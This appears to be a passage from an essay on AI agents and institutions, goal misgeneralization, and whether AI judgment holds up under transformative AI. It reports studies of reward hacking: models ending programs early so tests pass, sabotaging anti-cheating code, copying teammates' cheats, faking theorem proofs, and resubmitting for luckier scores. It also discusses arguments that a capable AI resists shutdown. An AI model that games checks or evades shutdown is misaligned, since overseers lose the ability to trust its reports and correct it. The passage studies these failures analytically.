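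A standard result in the economics of law shows how much traceability matters. Suppose an agent's mistake does harm worth *H*, and the victim can identify the responsible company with probability *q*. The company has the right incentive to take care if the damages it pays when caught are

*D* = *H* / *q*.

If each mistake does $1,000 of harm and victims can trace only one in twenty, damages for each traced mistake have to be $20,000 to match the harm from all twenty. Damages at that level would bankrupt most companies whose agents made hundreds of thousands of mistakes, and a company that can't pay has less reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance would help, since insurers would charge more for dangerous agents. But insurers set prices from past claims, which may be a poor guide to new kinds of agent.

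Other researchers would limit the damage before courts get involved. Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, suggest that agents could trade in markets partly separated from the human economy, so that a crash among agents would spread less easily. But the more isolated agents are, the less useful they become. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions. Institutions don't need to respond quickly to a harmful act that an agent refuses to commit, but refusal depends on the agent recognizing what is illegal in situations its designers didn't foresee.

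*Institutional AI* (2026) tested automatic enforcement in a simulated market. Language models ran competing firms and could raise profits by colluding to limit production. In one version, the models' instructions included a written ban on collusion. In another, a program monitored the market for signs of collusion and imposed penalties under published rules. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs without rules and in 5.6% with automatic penalties, while the written ban brought no reliable improvement.

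This is encouraging evidence that software can enforce rules at the speed of the agents it supervises. But the simulation was a favorable setting, because the program could see every decision and the researchers knew what collusion would look like. An automatic enforcer can also make mistakes quickly. If it checks one action a second and wrongly punishes one in a thousand, it will impose about 259 unjust penalties in 72 hours. The people it punishes need a way to appeal, and other people need time to review those appeals.

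### Institutions as a brake

One objection is that institutions limit how fast AI can affect the world, as Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan have recently argued. An agent may design a drug in an afternoon, but patients won't receive it until regulators have seen the results of clinical trials. The objection is strong wherever an institution has to approve an action before it takes effect. STOC's committee can take as long as it needs, and no paper enters the program while it waits for review. Too many submissions cause a backlog or careless reviews rather than a crash.

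The response-time formula applies to actions that need no approval, such as selling shares, sending messages or attacking a server. An institution could reduce the danger by requiring approval for more of these actions, as Limit Up–Limit Down does when it blocks trades at extreme prices. But waiting for people to approve actions would remove much of the speed that makes agents worth using, and attackers would ignore the requirement.

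Institutions can also use AI themselves. In *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC*, Woodruff announced a trial in which authors could get AI feedback on their papers. STOC promised not to store the papers or train models on them. For 2027, both authors and reviewers may use AI. PHP's developers used AI to find flaws and check reports, and without the AI-assisted audits they might have taken longer to finish the fix.

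AI helps most with steps delayed by a shortage of skilled labor. In 2024, PHP's developers already had several possible fixes, but they stalled because every option would harm somebody and their rules required agreement. Faster analysis might have clarified the trade-offs, but someone would still have had to choose. The move toward majority decisions addresses that delay more directly.

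## Whether novelty breaks goals, skills or both

An agent can fail in two ways when conditions change. It may lose its skill, as CLIP did with drawings after training only on photographs. Or it may keep its skill but use it for something its designers did not intend, which AI researchers call goal misgeneralization. The jewel beetles had a similar problem, since they could still find and mount their targets but chose bottles instead of females.

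More robust skills don't stop a system from pursuing the wrong goal, and they make it more likely to do so competently. Suppose a system keeps its skill in a new setting with probability *s* and, independently, keeps its intended goal with probability *g*. It does what its designers want with probability *s* × *g*, and competently does something else with probability *s* × (1 − *g*). If *g* is 0.9, raising *s* from 0.5 to 0.95 raises the chance that it does what its designers want from 45% to 85.5%, but also raises the chance that it competently does something else from 5% to 9.5%.

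### The argument from human evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that an AI system in sufficiently new conditions will tend to keep its skills but lose its intended goals. Their main example is humans. Biologists measure the success of genes by inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the copies an organism passes on through its own offspring and the relatives it helps.

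In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares points out that humans reached the moon although selection had never favored good rocket engineers. But humans did not adopt genetic fitness as their goal. Our ancestors could not have reasoned about it, and they ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. Their descendants can reason about it, but they invented condoms and kept enjoying good food. An earlier essay at Read the Sequences imagines agents that care only about fitness. They would see no point in sex with birth control and would stop eating candy as soon as it reduced their chances of reproducing.

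Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, develops the food example. In a passage summarized on a Bucknell University course site, an alien studies ancestral humans and fails to predict that their descendants will want ice cream. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares made a similar point about sweet and fatty food, saying that better technology turned a small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them into a large one. The evidence on human diet showed that the causes of obesity are less certain than this account suggests, but the example holds as long as a preference persisted after it stopped being useful.

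Soares also explains why skills should carry over to new conditions better than goals. Accurate reasoning helps with almost any goal, so many kinds of training teach it, and experience corrects bad reasoning. Experience doesn't correct an unintended goal in the same way, because a capable system can keep pursuing it successfully. Soares adds that greater skill tends to undermine safety training, since a system with almost any goal will achieve more of it if nobody shuts it down. He therefore expects a "sharp left turn," when skills suddenly extend far beyond the training conditions and the behavior that had reassured developers no longer holds.

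This prediction is hard to test in advance. Soares considers good answers to moral questions little evidence against it. He also admits that most of the warning signs he expects have already appeared, so people who doubt him now may keep doubting him until it is too late. He says he might change his mind if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he does not specify those thresholds.

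In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares modestly claims that people regularly sacrifice fitness for other things. For example, few would agree to die and be replaced by something that used their atoms to spread their genes, though a true fitness maximizer would accept. He also makes the stronger claim that if an AI valued goodness only the way people value fitness, the future would not be very good, because small differences between goals grow when a powerful system pursues those goals to extremes.

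The modest claim is clearly right, but the stronger one needs a further assumption. Suppose that, across the available actions, scores on an AI's goal and on ours both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.9. If the AI chooses an action that scores five standard deviations above average on its own goal, the expected score on ours is 4.5 standard deviations above average. Harder optimization doesn't ruin the result as long as the correlation holds, but it does if the two goals stop correlating at the extremes, as sweetness and energy did once people invented calorie-free sweeteners. Soares expects this to happen, but we can't tell from the human example how often it does.

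### Four replies

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope objects that the leap in human abilities had a cause that AI training lacks. Most animals' learning is lost when they die, so only slow genetic change passes to the next generation. A brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Once human culture preserved even one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned, knowledge could grow about 100,000 times faster than genes could change. Developers train a model's weights directly and keep the result, so AI can't make a similar leap by starting to preserve learning that was previously lost.

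Pope also denies that modern humans are like a trained model in a new setting. Each person learns afresh, so someone raised on ice cream is more like a new model trained on new data. This is a good reason not to expect AI to make a sudden leap just because humans did. It is less convincing about goals, because people also inherit what counts as a reward, so each generation learns with the same taste for sugar. Pope thinks rapid progress is possible if AI systems do AI research, but expects it to leave more room for experiments than human evolution did.

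Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, defends a narrower analogy that avoids part of this objection. He compares the genome to the code that programmers write, including the rewards it defines, and a human lifetime to a model's training. In this analogy, ice cream shows how a learner can find a source of reward that the designer never considered. The analogy fits agents that keep learning from rewards better than it fits models trained mainly to predict human text.

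Kaj Sotala, in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, disputes the premise that evolution aimed at fitness. He imagines breeding moths for a light color. Of 100 moths, he breeds all the light ones, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. The gene variant for lightness then has a fitness of 45, and the one for darkness 32.5. The breeder wanted light moths, and fitness only measures how strongly the breeding favored each variant. In nature, the favored trait also keeps changing. Soot from factories made dark peppered moths harder for birds to see, and cleaner air later reversed the advantage.

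Sotala argues that people still want most of what selection favored, including sex, children and their children's safety. He also thinks contraception is a poor example of a break with the past, because people had long limited their families by infanticide and neglect, and foragers had smaller families than farmers. If developers reward one thing consistently, he expects a model to stay closer to it than humans stayed to any single aim.

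Sotala is probably right that human desires have changed less than the moon-landing story suggests. But the same desire can have different consequences in a new environment, and developers care about the consequences. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, dynomight asks separately how well evolution divided reproduction into simpler goals and how well it made people pursue those goals. People pursue sweetness faithfully, but it is a poor goal in a world with cheap sugar. Developers who train models on user ratings or automatic tests could likewise end up with models that reliably pursue a poor goal.

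Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, doubts that people's indifference to their genes adds any evidence for concern. Selection determines what a system does in the situations it meets but leaves open what it does in others, and this is a worry even without the human example. He finds the human case mildly reassuring. On high estimates, there was about one killing for every four of our ancestors, so selection did not consistently act against killing, yet most people today are strongly averse to murder. The aversion seems weaker for methods unlike any in the past, such as drone strikes.

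Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training differs greatly from evolution. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of their book's online supplement, notes that natural selection could shape humans only through about 750 megabytes of DNA, while training adjusts billions or trillions of parameters directly. They suggest that genuine friendliness evolved partly because it was a simple way to look friendly with few genes. A model has room for many separate patterns of friendly behavior, so it may not need genuine friendliness to look friendly. If so, AI goals could end up stranger than ours, but human evolution would also be a weaker guide to them.

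The table shows what each view implies for trained models in new conditions.

| View | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Skills carry over and goals don't, even after good behavior in tests |
| Pope | Alignment methods mostly keep working as skills improve |
| Byrnes | Agents that learn from rewards find ways to earn them that nobody foresaw |
| Sotala | Models keep doing what training consistently rewarded |
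| Garfinkel | Good habits partly carry over, but weaken as situations become less familiar |

### From a video game to language models

The classic demonstration of goal misgeneralization comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. They trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the far end. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided monsters and jumped over obstacles, but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

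During training, "get the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward, so nothing favored one over the other. Placing the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but this worked because the researchers knew which two goals to separate. Beyond the reward, the agents had no information about what people wanted, whereas language models are trained on a great deal of text about it.

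Later work shows that this knowledge doesn't always help. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to cheat on coding tests by exploiting flaws in the grading, which is a form of reward hacking. One trick was to end the program early so that the tests appeared to pass. The models then misbehaved in other settings and tried, for example, to sabotage code meant to prevent cheating. Ordinary safety training made them behave well in conversation but not when they worked as agents, much like the pattern Garfinkel describes in people.

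Adding a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable there limited the spread to other kinds of misbehavior. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a commentary on the study, quotes the researchers' explanation that models had learned from human text to associate cheating with other bad behavior, and that the extra line broke this association. The commentary objects that changing the wording does not fix the problem. The result is still valuable evidence about goals, because rewarding the same cheating had quite different effects on other behavior depending on the instructions. The reward alone therefore did not determine which goals the model learned. The experiment also gives Pope some support, because developers could change the outcome in a way that natural selection never could.

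These models faced new conditions, but they had also been trained on a measure that rewarded cheating. Misunderstanding does not always explain the cheating either. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that models sometimes cheat after being told not to, even while mentioning the instruction in their written reasoning. MIRI has long argued that AI goals will go wrong, but this finding is about recorded behavior.

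### Cheating that spreads between agents

The new conditions can include other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task properly. They also forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, so an agent could pass the faulty test only by breaking that rule.

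When agents running the model GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file of everyone's previous submissions, which an automatic check had labeled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Seeing a cheat explains only part of the jump from 7% to 94%, because the team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Before any teammate had submitted work, 33% of the team agents cheated. When single agents were given the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Seeing a cheat still had a very large effect. In a later experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the file, one cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96%.

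About 80% of the agents ran on Luna, and other models responded differently. When they could see one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so how the models rank may depend on the task.

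Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it. Luna's copying rate fell from 96% to 68% when the file included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats copied them. Warnings worked better when they came early. After an honest agent warned its team in the chat, 20% cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it had already been accepted.

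Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The habit did not reliably last. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time on a new problem in the same conversation, against 32% for agents that had seen none. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. On the second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The weights never changed, so the agents seem to have adapted to their context, as in other in-context learning, without acquiring a lasting goal.

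### Mismatch or ordinary imitation

Information about what would be accepted seems to have affected cheating more than the presence of other agents did. Group size had little effect by itself. With an empty file, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and only 2 of 159 in teams of 256 did. A single agent told how acceptance worked was much more likely to cheat than an agent in either size of team. This counts against one reading of these results, that models' good behavior fails in groups because developers train and test them mostly individually.

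Imitation explains much of the cheating, but not all of it. Language models readily reuse solutions they find in their input, and a teammate's cheat was the only working code available. The details of the example mattered, since agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, compared with 11 of 84 for cheats written by the experimenters. But imitation can't explain why agents copied the same code more often when it was labeled accepted, or why some agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, with no cheat to copy.

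Imitation and mismatch are also compatible. Copying a colleague's accepted code is usually sensible because accepted code is usually right. In these experiments, the label no longer indicated what it used to, and an agent that relied on it fell into something like an evolutionary trap. This interpretation is plausible, but Vaid did not examine how the models were trained. Some may have practiced in teams or learned from tests that rewarded cheating.

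The problem also arises when no cheat has been planted. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents proving mathematical theorems. One found a way to redefine a theorem's symbols so that an unproven statement became trivially true. The automatic checker accepted the false proofs and added them to a shared library, where other agents found them while looking for good techniques. Some agents objected but could not stop the spread.

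Outside experiments, agents that find a cheat may already have been looking for one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this possibility about an incident where agents shared exploits on a message board. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decided which agents would see a cheat. Developers could also test for mismatch by training some models alone and others in teams where an audit sometimes rejects work that had been accepted, then giving both groups the same faulty test. If only the models trained alone copied the accepted cheat, their training conditions would be the likely cause.

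## Whether selected competence would hold during transformative AI

A researcher can tell from an agent's code whether it cheated on a test. It may take years to learn whether a government was right to let AI agents run its ports, or whether a company was right to trust AI with its safety research. People and AI models would both bring judgment shaped by past conditions to such decisions. The case for distrusting that judgment has four premises:

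1. Long-range decisions produce few results to learn from.
2. Selection among people, firms or models can still favor good long-range judgment, because those with poor judgment tend to fail.
3. Selection has tested that judgment only in past conditions.
4. Transformative AI would change those conditions.

If all four are true, past success is weak evidence of competence during transformative AI. Suppose the correlation between a decision-maker's record and its skill under the old conditions is 0.6, and the correlation between its skill under the old conditions and its skill under the new ones is 0.5. If the record is linked to future skill only through past skill, the correlation between record and future skill is the product of the two, 0.3, so the record accounts for only 9% of the variance in future skill. Scarce results lower the first correlation, and changed conditions lower the second.

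### Selecting for long-range judgment

Suppose a firm makes one major long-range decision every ten years. Firms with good judgment are right 70% of the time, other firms are right 50% of the time, and any firm that gets fewer than four out of every five decisions right goes out of business. If one firm in ten starts with good judgment, the share among the survivors is 24% after 50 years, 47% after 100 and 71% after 150. So selection can make good judgment more common even when nobody knows how to recognize it, but only over a very long period in which what counts as good judgment stays the same.

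Developers often replace an AI model within months, long before a 20-year plan it wrote could succeed or fail. They select models mainly on tasks with quick answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because software can check the solutions. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains that this method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Models do learn something about long-range decisions from text about how earlier decisions turned out, though people write more about famous successes than about forgotten failures.

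Selection also needs variety. If a thousand firms rely on the same model for long-range planning, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and there may be no better variant left to spread. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a similar danger in AI safety research. Research agents share weights and training data, so their errors are correlated. Suppose ten reviewers each miss 20% of flaws. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss the same flaw about once in ten million flaws. If a shared blind spot hides 5% of flaws from every reviewer, at least one flaw in twenty will get past all ten. Bowkis and colleagues argue that researchers who overlook such correlations could conclude that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is sabotaging the work.

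### How fast conditions would change

A few institutions, such as the Bank of England, survived the whole industrial revolution. But that change took generations, so they had time to replace both their people and their rules. If transformative AI arrives as slowly, institutions may be able to adapt in steps, as populations do when their environment changes slowly.

Institutions may also slow the change itself, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Narayanan (2026) qualified this view in a keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying that it holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through AI that improves AI. Researchers disagree about how likely such a discontinuity is. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI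 better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Even a 20% chance is too high for institutions to count on gradual change.

### What would stay the same

Transformative AI would leave much of the world unchanged. Steel would be just as strong and a valid proof would still be valid, so skills built on physics or mathematics should work as well in a world full of AI agents as they do now. Parts of strategy are mathematics too. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks among the three moves at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent, human or AI.

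This is a strong reply to the argument, but it doesn't cover skill at dealing with other agents, whose behavior can change. Suppose past opponents in rock-paper-scissors played rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each. Someone who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, gaining an average of 0.25 points per game. A tournament against these opponents would favor the paper player over a random player, who averages zero. If new opponents play scissors half the time and the other two moves a quarter each, the paper player loses an average of 0.25 points per game. Selection favored the strategy that depended on how others behaved because it earned more against past opponents.

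Outside two-player games with opposed interests, there is often no strategy that is safe whatever others do. For example, driving on the right is correct only where other people do it. An engineer's record should therefore remain informative for longer than a negotiator's or a trader's, because an engineer's success depends less on how others behave. Even in negotiation, some goals would persist, since agents working for people would still seek lower prices and fewer risks.

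### Three conditions for transfer

Competence is more likely to carry over if the new situation shares the structure of the old one, if feedback is quick and reliable, and if there is room to recover from errors. These conditions affect one another. If each independent attempt at a problem has a probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

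With a *p* of 2%, 150 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. But without feedback, the solver can't tell which attempt worked, and choosing one of the 150 at random brings the chance back to 2%. The chance is also 2% if the first failure is fatal. Feedback and room to recover are therefore most useful together. Shared structure raises *p*, so it can make up for the lack of both. If *p* is 90%, a single attempt without feedback will usually succeed.

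A shop that sets prices in an economy full of AI buyers may find its old rules useless, but it sees the results within days and can change its prices. A bridge builder gets one attempt but can rely on physics. A government deciding whether to hand military planning to AI may have no close precedent, no clear results for years and no easy way to reverse the decision.

The same conditions limit AI systems. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss the idea that products such as self-driving cars have to fail in the real world before they can learn from their failures. Collecting those failures takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

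### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics meets all three conditions, and AI has advanced there extremely fast. In 2026, an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), describes hundreds of other important AI results on questions that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had tried for decades to answer.

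Nobody had solved these problems before, so the models could not have copied the answers. But the rules of logic were the same as in training, a checker could reject a bad proof, and a failed attempt did no lasting harm. Their success is strong evidence that novelty alone doesn't make AI systems fail, but weaker evidence about their judgment. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or open new fields. A new field also takes much longer to evaluate than a proof does. Patel's interview with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson covers conceptual breakthroughs whose value takes up to a century to confirm.

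### Automated safety researchers

Safety research can also go well when success is measurable. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to reduce ten failures, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and saw its scores on several safety tests.

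Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compared the agents' methods with ideas from 28 people who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the human ideas covered. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. The agents' best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

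Chen and colleagues caution that the contest was unequal, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents needed 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea, and 14.5 hours on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The experiment is informative about transfer because the agents' success depended heavily on feedback and repeated attempts, so it doesn't show that their first idea would be good.

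The feedback also had to be reliable. When agents improved a model's score on only one test, the gains did not carry over to others. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model hoping for a luckier score. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three other sets of experiments and reports that scores often fail to capture the purpose of a safety task, and that people reading the agents' long records often form wrong impressions.

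*Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that early successes in automating safety work may leave little margin for error if the methods suddenly fail. An agent that finds a good method on its 90th attempt is very useful in the laboratory, but that record is little evidence of how it would perform when people have only one chance to align a system.

### Judging research proposals

A researcher choosing a project has to judge it before seeing any results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this skill on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Four researchers from a group of ten experienced researchers scored each one, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

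The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human experts. The other models scored close to chance, including some that led on general tests of AI agents. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the ranking of models is unreliable, but the gap between the best model and the experts is probably real.

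Models seem to fail partly because they rely on a misleading cue. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall score implies only about 23% on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question better, despite instructions not to focus on that. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on the same-question pairs by 17 percentage points. Developers train models to do what they are asked, so a habit rewarded in training may have lowered their accuracy here, though 18 pairs are too few to be sure.

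The experts' judgments are imperfect too, so a model that disagrees with them may sometimes be right. Before discussion, the experts agreed only 53% of the time, and a common reason for disagreement was that they had different expectations about how well a technique would generalize or how future AI would behave. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal and pointed out that the models could not search the web. Most importantly, nobody carried out the projects to check the experts' judgments.

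Other open-ended tests also show weaknesses. For *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the evaluation nonprofit METR had models design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees.

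### A growing chasm or a preview

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a related gap in data from inside AI companies. Extrapolations from benchmarks put the length of tasks that models can complete at 33 times the length they complete 80% of the time in OpenAI's own work, and 41 times the length at Google.

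Patel expects the advance in mathematics to reach AI research instead. Patel now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel reasons that AI companies need methods that make models better, not deep theory, and that an experiment can show whether a method works. Patel cites METR, which concluded after three months inside Anthropic that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

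Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that the hard part is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't exploit. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text, how fast it masters a new video game, and whether it could derive general relativity from knowledge available in 1700. Patel adds that developers first built reasoning models for school mathematics and simple coding, but these models became useful in many other fields.

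Both positions accept that AI is improving quickly wherever people can check the answers. Patel's case is persuasive for research that aims at a better score, but less so for long-range judgment, which has no equivalent of unseen text to predict. Chen and colleagues themselves worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. A lot therefore depends on whether training on checkable tasks also improves judgment on other tasks, a question readers raise in discussing Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Reasoning models suggest that it can, but the near-chance scores of some leading models on TASTE suggest that it doesn't happen automatically.

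### Separating novelty from missing feedback

AI systems or institutions could make poor decisions during transformative AI because conditions are new or because results arrive too late to learn from. The table compares how AI has performed so far under each combination of these two factors.

| | Quick, reliable feedback | Slow or unreliable feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind of task | Routine coding: strong | Choosing between ordinary safety proposals: weak |
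| New task | Open mathematical problems and, as ARC Prize found, unfamiliar games: strong | Long-range decisions during transformative AI: no results yet |

So far, missing feedback looks like the greater obstacle. But these tasks differ in many ways, and the new ones still had fixed rules. A fair test would change one thing at a time.

Researchers could start by testing whether missing feedback or novelty hurts the automated safety researchers' performance more. Some agents would see their scores at once, others after a delay, and others never. Each group would work on some failures that the literature covers well and some that nobody has studied. If agents without scores did badly on both kinds of failure, missing feedback would be the main cause. If agents with immediate scores did well on the familiar failures and badly on the new ones, the main cause would be novelty. An earlier result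 hints that familiar knowledge matters, since agents that worked on flattery without first reviewing the literature closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%, though each figure comes from a single run.

Judgment needs to be tested against results. A comment on *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* proposes taking a model whose training ended just after the release of a new defense against attacks on AI, asking the model how to defeat that defense, and comparing its answer with the attack that later worked. With enough such cases, researchers could compare accuracy in established fields with accuracy in fields that barely existed at the training cutoff. Low accuracy in both would suggest that novelty isn't the main cause. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a much larger set of 1,099 machine learning proposals, but its labels come from reviewers' scores, so it has the same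 limitation as TASTE.

Researchers could then train a model on the outcomes of thousands of past projects and test it again. If its judgment improved in both old and new fields, that would show that the model had mainly lacked feedback. If its judgment improved only in the old fields, its new skill would depend on conditions that the new fields don't share. Giving models examples of experts' preferences on TASTE, a small step in this direction, helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Claude Opus 5. The models often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

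The same design would work for people. Forecasters could answer questions about familiar and unfamiliar subjects, with half the forecasters learning the results every week and the other half only at the end. If weekly results made forecasters as accurate on unfamiliar subjects as on familiar ones, institutions would have good reason to break long-range plans into steps whose results they can check early.
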